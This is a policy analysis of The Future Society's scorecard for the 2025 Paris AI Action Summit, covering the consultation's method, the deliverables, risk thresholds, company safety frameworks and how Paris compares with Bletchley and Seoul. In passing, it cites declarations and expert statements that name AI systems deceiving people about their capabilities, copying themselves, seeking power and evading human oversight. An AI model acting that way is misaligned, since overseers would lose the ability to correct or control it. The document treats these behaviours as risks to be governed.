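# The Future Society's assessment of what the Paris AI Action Summit delivered

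## The Future Society and the consultation before the Paris summit

On 28 February 2025, The Future Society (TFS), a nonprofit that works on AI governance, published an assessment titled "Did the Paris AI Action Summit Deliver on the Priorities of Citizens and Experts?". TFS compared the results of the international summit, which France had hosted on 10 and 11 February, with the recommendations of a public consultation that TFS had helped run the previous autumn. It estimated that 55% of the recommendations had been implemented.

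TFS began in 2014 as an incubator at the Harvard Kennedy School and later became an independent think tank, according to InfluenceWatch's *The Future Society*. Longterm Wiki lists its income as philanthropic donations and service contracts with governments and intergovernmental organisations. In Idealist's *The Future Society* profile, TFS describes itself as developing and advocating for governance mechanisms, from binding laws to voluntary company policies, so it had its own policy preferences when it came to Paris. The Paris summit was the third in a series, after Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023 and South Korea's summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. France replaced "safety" in the title with "action", which CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* takes to mean the adoption of AI.

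### What a summit can produce

None of these meetings makes law. Governments negotiate a declaration and choose whether to sign it, and a signatory that then does nothing faces no penalty. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* reports that the United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration, the "Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet" (the Paris Statement). Side initiatives have no more legal force. Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, which also covers the later summit in India, describes the initiatives announced there as "again, voluntary and non-binding".

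For that reason, people who want something from a summit tend to ask for a deliverable, a concrete product that the hosts can announce and outsiders can later look for, such as a fund, a scientific report, a technical standard or a mechanism for tracking promises. One example is Current AI, a platform for public-interest AI that France launched in Paris with Kenya, Germany, Chile and other founding members. Anne Bouverot, the French special envoy, named deliverables as the summit's top goal, according to *AI risk thresholds*, a set of recommendations from the Brussels think tank CFG.

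CFG focused on one deliverable, risk thresholds. A risk threshold is a level of capability or risk, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. For example, a developer might test each new model for its ability to help a novice make a biological weapon. A threshold would set how much help is too much, and what the developer must then do, before anyone has seen the test results. At Seoul, governments discussed thresholds at which the risks from frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models then available) would be severe without mitigation. Sixteen developers also promised there, in the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments, to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit. CFG argued that other safety-critical industries already work with international thresholds and that AI could do so without losing innovation.

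### The citizen consultation

Five organisations ran the consultation in partnership with the French presidency: TFS, Sciences Po's Technology and Global Affairs Innovation Hub, the AI and Society Institute at the École normale supérieure, the French Digital Council (CNNum, an advisory body) and Make.org, which runs a platform for mass online consultations. They opened two tracks on 18 September 2024 with a launch notice, *AI and Democracy*. Members of the public could submit and vote on ideas in an online debate, while academics, research institutes and civil society organisations could send written contributions on the summit's themes. The insurer AXA and the consultancy Capgemini Invent supported the consultation.

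The Future Society had run a similar exercise for *A Global Civic Debate on Governing the Rise of Artificial Intelligence* (2018), drawing 2,200 participants in five languages. The Paris exercise was larger, and The Future Society described it as the first time preparations for a global AI summit had included engagement on this scale. Britain had also consulted widely before the Bletchley summit, but the public consultation cited in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit* summary concerned a white paper on domestic regulation.

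The public track had one question, which Make.org also used as the title of its report, *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?* (2024). The report lists 11,661 participants, 575 proposals and 121,325 votes by the close on 4 November. Moderation left 502 valid proposals.

Each proposal on the platform is a sentence or two, typically beginning "We need to". A visitor votes for it, against it or neutral, and can attach a label such as "Favourite", "Realistic", "Obvious" or "Nonsense!". Make.org then sorts the proposals by their votes:

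- More than 60% in favour puts a proposal in the "consensus zone".
- Less than 60% in favour, with more than 15% against, puts it in the "controversy zone".
- Proposals with more than 60% against, or more than 40% neutral, fall into neither zone.

Analysts next trimmed the borderline cases. A consensus proposal had to clear 63% in favour to stay, and a controversial one had to have under 55% in favour and over 20% against. They grouped what remained by meaning and arrived at 15 popular ideas and 9 controversial ones. (The 15 popular ideas are not the 15 deliverables discussed below; the number is a coincidence.)

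The ideas with the broadest support were about control. Make.org's online results page, also titled *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, shows the highest agreement, 86%, for "Monitor the expansion of AI and better define its role in society". Harmonising ethics and global governance received 85%, safeguarding democracies 84% and stronger legal frameworks 81%. These headings are broad, and the first covers 34 proposals, some about keeping AI under human control and others about preserving human contact in learning and social life. Under the second, participants asked for a global or European ethics committee and for reports on AI modelled on those of the IPCC, the UN's climate panel.

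Proposals for using AI drew less support, except in medical diagnosis, forecasting natural disasters and gradual improvements to public services. The consultation's largest cluster, 56 proposals for easing administrative procedures with AI, was among the controversial ideas. One of these proposals, to simplify all administrative procedures and rules, received 43% for and 43% against. A proposal to save money by bringing AI management tools into hospital administration received 28% for and 59% against.

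### From expert contributions to fifteen deliverables

TFS led the expert track. More than 200 academics, nonprofits, unions and scientific organisations on five continents took part, and The Future Society described its method as "structured dialogue and in-depth analysis", with attention to who would carry out each measure and how. The team turned the material into 15 deliverables in five priority areas. In its summary of the final report TFS singled out these:

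| Priority area | What participants asked for |
|---|---|
| Global multistakeholder AI governance | An International Scientific Cooperation on AI Risks; new mechanisms to give civil society and the Global South a meaningful part |
| Shared standards for safe AI | An AI Corporation Commitments Report Card; clear thresholds for oversight |
| Universal AI education | A Global AI Education and Critical Thinking Initiative; an international task force on labour market disruption |
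| Environmental sustainability | A "GreenAI Leaderboard"; mandatory efficiency standards |
| Public interest solutions | Applications in healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation |

OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems without exposing private data, wrote in *Towards an inclusive AI governance process ahead of the AI Action Summit* that its submission had inspired four of the deliverables on the list.

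The first was a set of global auditing standards, which could cover risk evaluation before release, monitoring of live systems, independent audits that include red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave), and assessment of effects after release. The second was the report card. Nobody was checking whether companies kept the promises they had made at earlier summits, so OpenMined proposed ways to verify compliance while protecting sensitive information. The third was a testing framework for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, the government bodies that evaluate frontier models. The network had set its priorities at a meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 and now needed shared protocols and a coordinating arm to run joint tests. The fourth, an "AI Commons", would let citizens, especially from marginalised communities, help design the systems that affect them.

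That is a lot of influence for one organisation among more than 200, and three of its four ideas would create demand for the kind of verification that OpenMined develops. The ideas may still be good, but the deliverables are better read as a selection of specialist proposals than as the result of a vote. A ranking came only after the summit, when 44 civil society organisations ranked ten governance measures for *10 AI Governance Priorities* (Jeanmaire, Galissaire et al., 2025), a joint publication of TFS and the French think tank Renaissance Numérique. The measures came from a workshop at the summit that built on the consultation.

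Some of the deliverables would also be harder for a summit to achieve than others. A nonprofit with some funding can publish a leaderboard, but mandatory efficiency standards require legislatures to act. Oversight thresholds require agreement on a number or a test, and someone with the authority to act when a developer crosses a threshold.

### Handover and "constructive vigilance"

The summit's envoys received the consultation's results in December 2024, the month the launch notice had set for presenting a summary to the organisers. The heads of government arrived about two months later.

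On 11 February 2025, the second day of the summit, Caroline Jeanmaire of TFS presented the results to nearly 100 experts at an official side event. Renaissance Numérique (2025), a co-organiser, summarised what citizens and experts expected of governments and companies as "constructive vigilance". TFS uses the phrase for the consultation's overall message, which was to pursue the benefits of AI with strong safeguards. In its earlier summary of the final report, TFS wrote that participants favoured targeted use of AI where it has shown its value and its risks are manageable.

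This description is fair for the popular ideas, but the word "constructive" does not cover everyone who voted. Two of the controversial proposals on the results page called for ending the use of AI, and both drew more votes for than against. A call to stop using AI because of its perverse uses had 49% for and 39% against, and a call to ban AI outright had 44% for and 38% against. These were only two of some 500 proposals, and neither came near the 60% line.

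### What the numbers can show

Participants in the consultation were self-selected. The launch notice invited anyone to vote, in English or French, so the results can't be treated as a measure of public opinion in France or worldwide. People who choose to take part can differ widely from the general population. *Digital Technology is a Collective Matter*, from the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, reports that managers and senior professionals made up 45% of the 6,122 respondents to a later online consultation in France, while manual workers made up 0.4%. Make.org published no figures on occupation for the summit consultation.

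It also did not publish a breakdown by country. TFS wrote of citizens "worldwide", and the platform was open to them, but the citizen report gives only gender, age and status, and compares these demographics with the French population as counted by INSEE, the national statistics office. Much of its commentary concerns French schools, French public investment and European law. Participants were most likely mainly French, with an unknown number from other countries. They were also older than the French population. People aged 55 and over cast 53% of the votes but make up 42% of the population, while those aged 25 to 44 cast 18% and make up 29%.

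Make.org expresses support as a share of the votes on a proposal or a group of similar proposals, with neutral votes included in the total. A figure such as 68% or 77% therefore means that 68 or 77 of every 100 votes on that subject were in favour, not that this share of the 11,661 participants supported the idea. Most participants never voted on it, since the average participant cast about ten votes on a list of some 500 proposals. The average proposal received roughly 240 votes, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about six points either way.

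Make.org built the popular ideas only from proposals with more than 63% in favour, so their high support is partly a result of that selection. A score of 68% would be near the minimum for an idea on that list, while the 86% for monitoring AI's expansion is strong.

There is also a gap between the two tracks. Citizens voted on sentences written by other citizens, and the 24 ideas in the citizen report include neither a commitments report card nor a testing framework for safety institutes. Anyone who attaches a level of public support to one of the 15 deliverables is therefore judging that it would serve a wish citizens expressed in more general terms. That judgement is often easy to accept. People who want AI monitored and want stronger legal frameworks would probably welcome a check on corporate promises. But the votes don't show whether they would also accept a particular capability threshold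 or its drawbacks.

The consultation still provides useful, if narrower, evidence. It brought a wide range of demands to the organisers and identified ideas that met little resistance among several thousand people interested in the subject. The contrast between support for oversight and division over office automation is also large enough that modest errors in the sample would not erase it.

Civil society groups around the Bletchley summit had tried a different method, the People's Panel on AI, in which a small group of members of the public deliberated for about 30 hours with professional facilitators from Hopkins Van Mil. Davies, in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 6*, describes a findings report that sets out the thinking behind the panel's recommendations and the red lines its members wanted, including no replacement of people in critical roles such as judges and jurors. Such a small group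 cannot show how common a view is, but its members could hear evidence, argue and change their minds, which visitors to Make.org had little chance to do with a list of one-sentence proposals. Make.org participants also opposed one use of AI in the courts, with 33% in favour and 55% against a proposal to have AI help judges manage and apply sentences for repeat offenders.

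## What the assessment credited and what it found missing

The Future Society lists Current AI, a network of observatories on AI and work, an energy leaderboard and an international scientific report among the summit's successes. The gaps it lists include risk thresholds, corporate accountability, a framework for including civil society, and education programmes. The successes supply money or information. Unlike risk thresholds and corporate accountability, none of them would require AI developers to change what they do.

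TFS's executive director, Nicolas Moës, had reacted similarly before the summit opened. Transformer's *Leaked* printed a draft of the Paris Statement from 30 January 2025, with comments from several experts. Moës called a planned observatory on AI's energy use an "important step forward" that matched the consultation's recommendations, and the public-interest AI platform "promising". He also wanted "stronger international efforts to guard against systemic risks". Others were more critical of the draft. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the UK AI Safety Institute, said it contained nothing concrete on technical research or government testing.

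### The successes

Current AI is the largest item. TFS put its launch funding at €400 million and its target at €2.5 billion, so it started with 16% of the target. (techUK gives the launch sum in dollars, but the difference is small because the euro was then worth only a few cents more.) In the leaked draft, governments said the platform would reduce fragmentation among existing public and private projects and support work on data, model development, auditing, computing power and talent. According to Transformer, a slide deck that Politico obtained included more specific plans for linguistic diversity, tools for trust and safety, and a "global media trust" through which media outlets could bargain collectively with AI companies.

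The Current AI fund could pay for the public-interest applications experts wanted in healthcare, climate action and the fight against disinformation. Citizens were less sure about such applications. In *What are your ideas for shaping AI to serve the public good?*, Make.org placed "Address public interest issues through AI" among the controversial ideas. That heading covers 17 proposals to use AI against problems such as food shortages, armed conflict and homelessness, and to build tools and share them globally. The same participants liked using AI for medical diagnosis and disaster forecasting, so citizen support for Current AI would depend on which projects it chose to fund.

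Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review* treats Current AI and a new environmental coalition as the summit's two major initiatives. It reports that attendees saw a tension between the public-interest rhetoric and the direction in which companies were actually taking AI. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, welcomed the backing for Current AI but stressed in Digital Journal's *How to build AI as a force for social good?* (2025) that its value would depend on follow-through.

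TFS counts 11 countries in the network of observatories on AI and work. Governments wrote in the draft that the network would help them anticipate how AI will affect workplaces, training and education. This is useful, since nobody can plan well for job losses without data, and data from 11 countries is better than data from one. But the consultation asked for more. The experts wanted an international task force to address labour market disruption, and the popular citizen proposals on work called for countermeasures against widespread job loss and solutions for people who lose their jobs. Half credit seems about right, because an observatory can track the disappearance of clerical jobs, for example, but someone else has to decide what to do about it.

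The AI Energy Score is the closest match on the list. The Future Society's *Citizens and Experts Unite* had reported support for a "GreenAI Leaderboard", and the summit produced a leaderboard that compares how much energy AI models use on standard tasks. The experts had also asked for mandatory efficiency standards, which did not follow. Without them, a company can ignore a poor score unless its customers care. The popular citizen idea of limiting AI's environmental impact went further, with proposals to modernise data centres and even to halt AI's development if it became too harmful.

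The Paris summit also launched the Coalition for Sustainable AI, with 91 partners. A year later, the coalition still lacked a common approach to guidance and standards. Its paper for the India summit of February 2026 called for one and warned that contradictory methodologies could undermine global efforts (Coalition for Sustainable AI, 2026). A common approach matters for any leaderboard, because a ranking by energy use during standard tasks can differ from one that includes training or chip manufacturing.

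Some civil society groups thought the whole environmental effort was misdirected. AlgorithmWatch's *AI Action Summit in Paris* argued that governments should have challenged the "bigger-is-better" approach of the large technology companies. AlgorithmWatch joined a separate coalition of more than 100 civil society organisations. The digital rights group EFF complained that the main programme had no panel on sustainability or discrimination. Governments wrote in the draft statement that a summit had discussed AI and energy for the first time. Both accounts can be true if the discussion took place outside the main panels.

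The International AI Safety Report meets two requests. Experts had asked for international scientific cooperation on AI risks, and citizens had asked for something like the IPCC's climate reports. techUK puts the report's publication first among the summit's four key developments. But governments had started that work at Bletchley, a year before the consultation ended, so the report was not a response to these requests.

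### The gaps

TFS gave 68% as the citizen support for risk thresholds, though nobody had voted on thresholds as such.

CFG wanted the countries at the Paris summit to agree that international thresholds were necessary, and to commit after the summit to helping develop and implement them. It did not ask for finished numbers. Countries could later adopt the thresholds through national regulation or treaties, as they do in nuclear power and aviation.

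Transformer pointed out that the draft contained no thresholds and no plan for developing them, although governments had committed in Seoul to work on proposals before Paris. The drafters praised the earlier summits, noted the voluntary commitments made there and promised more work on transparency and on risks to information integrity. The final text, published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), opens in almost the same words and also has no thresholds.

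A developer that has already trained an expensive model, announced a release date and seen a worrying test result has strong reasons to decide that the result is acceptable. A threshold agreed beforehand, especially with outsiders, is harder to argue away. In the survey that TFS and Renaissance Numérique ran after the summit, Jeanmaire and colleagues found that civil society organisations gave their highest score to legally binding "red lines", which are stricter than thresholds because they prohibit some systems altogether. As an example, Jeanmaire and colleagues cite an earlier expert statement from Beijing that proposed prohibiting AI systems that copy themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive people about their capabilities. In the same publication, the computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that developers should have to show with high confidence that their systems will never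 behave in these ways.

One reason to wait is that a badly chosen threshold could block harmless models or, worse, certify dangerous ones, and governments would find it hard to revise once they had agreed on it. The summit's leadership had a different objection. Anne Bouverot, the French envoy, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was "no evidence" for them. This helps explain why thresholds were missing, but it is a weak reason for not starting on them. A threshold is mostly an agreement about what test result would change people's minds, and people can reach that agreement even if they disagree about how likely the danger is.

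TFS reported 77% support for corporate accountability. The experts had asked for a report card on companies' promises, but the summit instead produced another promise. Partnership on AI's *The AI Action Summit* describes a pledge by companies on trustworthy AI in the workplace. Partnership on AI also wanted to pull together efforts in auditing, standards, disclosure and evaluation, which it described as often fragmented.

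David Harris of the University of California, Berkeley, told Jeanmaire and colleagues that companies have a fundamental conflict of interest when they evaluate their own products for legal compliance, so certified third parties should do it instead. The civil society organisations grouped independent audits with verification of safety commitments and penalties for companies that break them, and ranked the group second of ten priorities.

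Private groups have since done part of the job. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cites a civil society tracker that found only six of the sixteen Seoul signatories had fully met their promises. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on catastrophic AI risk, published grades for nine companies. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), seven outside reviewers graded the companies on 37 indicators in six categories. The nine companies did worst, on average, in existential safety. The reviewers gave credit for interpretability research (the study of what happens inside a model) and for monitoring models' written reasoning, but judged that these measures would not keep a sufficiently capable system under human control.

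So a report card does not need a summit, but the private version is weaker because it has less information. The reviewers relied largely on public material and a survey, which Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer. An official report card could do better if governments gave its reviewers access to internal test results, or at least penalized companies that refused it. Otherwise, it would mostly repeat the private groups' work with official status.

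The third gap concerns who takes part. The experts wanted new mechanisms to give civil society and the Global South a meaningful role, and governments responded in the draft by recognising "the need for inclusive multistakeholder dialogues". The summit held official side events, but EFF counted notably more industry representatives than civil society leaders among the speakers.

Proposals for including civil society were available before the summit. Renaissance Numérique (2025) held three day-long seminars with more than 40 experts during 2024, and published three measures four days before the summit began. A standing framework would also stay in place when the host changes. The Global Network Initiative argues that without a transparent way of choosing hosts, or an agenda covering several years, civil society groups can only react to whatever the next host decides. The argument for including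 the Global South is partly practical. Jhalak Kakkar, who directs a governance centre at National Law University in Delhi, told Jeanmaire and colleagues that systems developed in high-resource environments often cause unintended harm in places with fewer resources, and that local organisations know the conditions there. TFS's judgement on this item should be treated with some care because TFS is a nonprofit and belongs to the sector that would gain a seat, though EFF and the Global Network Initiative reached similar judgements.

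Education has the weakest case of all the gaps. The experts proposed a Global AI Education and Critical Thinking Initiative, but the leaked draft uses the word "education" only once, in the sentence about the observatories. The citizen report shows a real need, since only seven countries in the world have AI training programmes or frameworks for teachers. It also shows that training people in ethical use and in AI's biases was popular with citizens, while integrating AI into school curricula, both as a subject and as a tool, was controversial. A global programme would have had to choose between these approaches or combine them. Civil society organisations did not treat education as urgent. In the later survey it appeared only within a broader item on beneficial uses, which ranked eighth of ten.

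### Testing the 55%

The consultation produced 15 deliverables. TFS can't have reached 55% by giving each one full, half or no credit, but the figure alone doesn't show how it did count them.

| Way of counting | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole credits | 8 ÷ 15 | 53% |
| Whole credits | 9 ÷ 15 | 60% |
| Half credits | 8.5 ÷ 15 | 57% |
| Quarter credits | 8.25 ÷ 15 | 55% |
| A longer list of 20 recommendations | 11 ÷ 20 | 55% |

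Giving credit in thirds doesn't produce 55% either, since 8⅓ out of 15 rounds to 56%. TFS must have used finer credit, a different denominator or averaging. For example, scores of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 25% in the five priority areas would average exactly 55%. These methods are all reasonable, but the meaning of the score depends on which one TFS used. A summit could get 55% by fully delivering about half the list and ignoring the rest, or by making a little progress on everything.

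The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto deals with this problem by publishing a compliance score for each G7 member on each commitment. It gives a member +1 for keeping a commitment, 0 for partly keeping it and −1 for failing, and converts the average into a percentage. A country that partly kept every commitment would get 50%, as would one that kept half and broke half, but the breakdown shows which it was. In the Paris assessment, the named successes and gaps are more informative than the total.

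#### Weighting

If TFS weighted the 15 deliverables equally, each was worth 6.7 percentage points, and full marks for an energy leaderboard would fully offset a zero for risk thresholds. Few people who worry about severe AI risks would consider the two equally important, and the organisations that TFS surveyed apparently wouldn't either.

The organisations' rankings allow a rough test of whether Paris delivered what they considered most urgent. Each organisation's first choice received ten points, its second nine and so on, and Jeanmaire and colleagues published the averages. Red lines averaged 7.25, while sustainability, equity and labour protections averaged 3.57. A generous reading is that Paris fully delivered three of the ten priorities: sustainability, equity and labour protections, scientific reports (4.21) and beneficial AI collaborations (3.77). That is 30% if all ten count equally,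 but 24% (11.55 out of 48.82) if they are weighted by survey points. The weighted score is lower because the summit did better on the priorities these organisations considered less urgent.

The test is limited because the ten priorities differ from the 15 deliverables, and ranks don't show how much more one item matters than another. The survey also ran from 15 to 25 February, just after the summit, so some organisations may have ranked an item highly because the summit had left it undone. Equal weighting also has a good defence, since nobody has to trust the scorer's priorities. If TFS had given thresholds triple weight, critics could fairly have said that it had built its own policy agenda into the result. TFS also named the missing items alongside the score, so anyone who cares mainly about thresholds could see that the summit had failed on them.

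#### Announcements

TFS published its assessment 17 days after the summit closed, when Current AI and the observatories could hardly have achieved much. TFS could check only whether governments and companies had announced what the consultation had asked for, and "implemented" is a strong word for that. If an announcement counted for half the credit and delivery for the other half, the score at the end of February 2025 would have been about 28%.

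The best reply is that the consultation asked for deliverables, and a summit's deliverables are announcements. It would be odd to mark Paris down in February for not finishing work that was due to take years. This is fair as long as someone later checks whether the work was done. The Global Network Initiative warns that summits have no formal monitoring, so their commitments "risk becoming performative". In 2025 Jeanmaire and colleagues, three of whom worked for TFS, gave a more cautious and better description, writing that Paris had "partly addressed" the gaps in governance. They cited Current AI, the work observatories and the energy leaderboard, but thought that major risks would probably remain unchecked without enforceable mechanisms.

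#### Grading its own list

TFS helped write the list of deliverables and then judged how many the summit had met. It had reasons to lean either way, since a high score would make the consultation look influential and a low one would support TFS's case for stronger governance. Harris's complaint about companies that "grade their own homework" applies in a milder form, because TFS was grading the governments' work.

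In its defence, The Future Society knew better than most what each deliverable meant, and its 55% figure is modest. If it had wanted to advertise its influence, it could have reported only the four or five best matches. Outside graders, like the seven who scored companies for the Future of Life Institute, would have been an improvement, but someone would still have had to choose what they graded.

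A larger problem is that readers may take "55% of recommendations implemented" to mean that governments read the recommendations and acted on them. The envoys received the consultation results in December 2024, and the 30 January draft already included the public-interest platform and both kinds of observatory. Raising €400 million from governments, companies and philanthropies usually takes longer than two months, so France had probably been planning Current AI before the results arrived. The consultation may have strengthened the case for some items or shaped their details. The score measures how far the summit's outcomes overlapped with the recommendations, and most of that overlap could have existed without the consultation.

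## How Paris compares with Bletchley and Seoul on safety

TFS scored Paris against the consultation, so a summit could do less about severe risks than its predecessors and still score well. TFS compared Paris with earlier summits on public participation, but the safety comparison below is based on the texts that governments and companies agreed at the three summits, not on TFS's work.

### What governments and companies agreed

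*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists 28 countries and the European Union. These governments singled out frontier AI, fearing that people would misuse it or that developers would lose control of systems that did not follow human intent. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and wrote that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They made softer commitments, resolving to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop risk-based policies at home and meet again in 2024.

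Ministers told the UK Parliament that Britain had launched the world's first AI Safety Institute and that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, would lead a "State of the Science" report on frontier AI. They had also encouraged leading developers to publish safety policies before the Bletchley summit.

Seoul was more specific. The Australian government's copy of *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains three government texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the declaration and a statement of intent on cooperation between AI safety institutes. Under that statement, the institutes might share information about models, monitor safety incidents and build tests together. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU signed a longer statement that described two kinds of severe risk. A model might help non-state actors obtain chemical or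 biological weapons, or it might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission.

The ministers also wrote the passage on risk thresholds that critics of Paris often cite, which has no equivalent in the leaders' declaration. They "plan to collaborate" with companies, civil society and academics to identify the thresholds, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration in advance of" the Paris summit. This is weaker than a commitment to have thresholds by Paris, and weaker than the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, which announced that countries were "agreeing for the first time to develop shared risk thresholds". Strictly speaking, governments broke no promise when they arrived in Paris without thresholds, although they had chosen the task and the date themselves.

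Sixteen companies promised more than the governments did. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI governance documents, sets out eight commitments. Each company would:

- set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless it mitigated them, and explain how it had chosen them;
- monitor how close its models were to those thresholds;
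- "in the extreme", not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below them;
- publish a safety framework showing all this by the Paris summit.

Each company chose its own thresholds, with input from its home government "as appropriate". Each also promised to explain how outsiders are involved, "if at all", in checking its compliance, so a company that involves no outsiders could keep the promise by saying so.

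The Paris Statement, in the text published by the Prime Minister of Canada, has one short paragraph on safety, which mentions only the risk to information integrity. The document does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. Most of it concerns digital divides, market concentration, work, energy and international cooperation. The signatories did reaffirm their commitment to two UN projects, a Global Dialogue on AI governance and an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

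| | Bletchley, November 2023 | Seoul, May 2024 | Paris, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe risks named | Misuse in cybersecurity and biotechnology; loss of control | Chemical and biological weapons; evasion of human oversight | None |
| Government promises | Shared science, national policies, another meeting | Cooperation between safety institutes; an ambition to propose thresholds before Paris | More work on transparency and information integrity; support for the two UN projects |
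| Company promises | No joint pledge | Safety frameworks with thresholds, from sixteen developers | A pledge on trustworthy AI in the workplace |
| Institutions and reports | First AI safety institutes; scientific report commissioned | Interim scientific report; plan for a network of institutes | Final scientific report, released just before; Current AI; observatories |
| Signatories | 28 countries and the EU | Leaders: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers: 27 countries and the EU | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission |
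| United States and United Kingdom | Signed | Signed | Did not sign |
| China | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |

### The refusals

The number of Paris signatories depends on when they were counted. The Élysée told Reuters reporters Pineau, Kar-Gupta and MacAskill that more countries might sign after the event, and Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations* later counted 61 countries. The Canadian list includes 22 of the 28 Bletchley countries. The missing six are the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the Philippines.

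A British spokesperson said that the statement "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or do enough on "harder questions around national security". In *The Paris AI Summit*, a commentary from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green suspected that Britain was also aligning itself with Washington and preferred lighter regulation than the EU's. Days after the summit, CSIS notes, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, which fits either explanation.

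The United States gave no official reason for not signing the summit statement. CSIS reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism, inclusivity, diversity and the environment. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cites a report in *The Times* that they had wanted no mention of existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the UN. The final text mentions the UN and the environment. It doesn't mention existential risk, but neither did the leaked draft of 30 January, ten days after the Trump administration took office. Last-minute American pressure in Paris therefore can't explain the omission, though earlier pressure might.

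Vice President J.D. Vance explained the administration's general view in a speech on the second day. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he began, "I'm not here this morning to talk about AI safety," and later said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He attacked European digital regulation, promised that AI would make workers more productive without replacing them, and argued that large technology companies call for safety rules because the rules keep out smaller competitors. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* welcomed the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, agreed with Vance that regulation can be excessive but thought the companies generally lobby against it.

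The number of signatories is a poor measure of a summit's contribution to safety. Britain said it declined to sign partly because the text did too little on national security, while the United States seems to have declined because the text did too much on other subjects. The Future of Life Institute urged countries not to sign because it found the declaration vague. Of the 27 countries whose ministers had planned in Seoul to propose thresholds, 21 signed the Paris text, which contains no thresholds.

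### A report that began at Bletchley

The Paris hosts contributed little to the International AI Safety Report, which TFS credited to Paris. The report was commissioned at Bletchley, and Bengio presented an interim version in Seoul, where ministers wrote that they looked forward to the final one "ahead of the AI Action Summit in France". More than 90 experts worked on the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which came out in January, and a foreword presents both the report and the coming summit as continuations of Bletchley and Seoul.

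Wildeford, who calls the report well done, highlights its finding that AI capabilities could advance slowly or extremely fast. The experts also found evidence that AI might help people hack computers or carry out biological attacks, and described methods for managing such risks as immature. The summit could have funded better methods, or at least listed the risks it accepted as real. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* both say that organisers relegated discussion of the report to a back room. The Paris Statement does not mention the report.

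TFS could fairly record that citizens and experts had got the scientific report they wanted, but it could not fairly credit Paris with providing it. If TFS gave the report full credit and weighted all 15 deliverables equally, removing that credit would lower the score from 55% to about 48%. France did support the project, and the summit date gave the report's authors a deadline and an audience, though ministers had set that deadline in Seoul. The work has continued, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) appeared the following February.

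### Unfinished business from Seoul

Two of the gaps TFS identified, risk thresholds and corporate accountability, were on the agenda before anyone voted in the consultation. France shared responsibility for the missing threshold proposals with other governments, including Britain, which had co-chaired the Seoul summit, and the United States, which had signed the same ministerial statement.

Just after the deadline, The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors technology companies, published the Seoul Commitment Tracker, which found only six of the sixteen companies in full compliance. ITU reports that four of the others had partly met the commitments and six had not met them. The Midas Project (2025) gave its highest grade, a B-, to Anthropic and gave six companies an F. It found the thresholds vague and incomplete across all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft.

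Wildeford read the same record more kindly, praising the new frameworks from Meta, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI and calling it a milestone that every top company investing billions in AI now had one. The Midas Project listed Meta and xAI among the companies that had not fully met the promise. Both can be right, since a company can publish a framework that omits some of what it promised to include. Neither reported anything good about Mistral, the French developer that the hosts were promoting, which had signed in Seoul but published no framework.

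The deadline seems to have had most of its effect by February 2025. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists twelve companies with frameworks in December 2025 in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but Magic and NVIDIA were not among the original sixteen signatories. That leaves ten, the same number that had fully or partly met the commitments in the tracker ten months earlier. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names Mistral, Inflection AI, Zhipu AI and the UAE's Technology Innovation Institute among the signatories without a framework. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices.

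Publishing a framework also fulfils only part of the promise. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, some of which came from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They thought the low scores might be natural in a young field. The more serious finding was that the commitments were often too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company had kept them, even though the companies had agreed in Seoul that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

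The most demanding promise was not to develop a model whose risks exceed a threshold. In July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause at specified danger thresholds, according to Axios. The institute has long campaigned for stronger action, and its reviewers share its concerns, but anyone can check the finding against the companies' policies.

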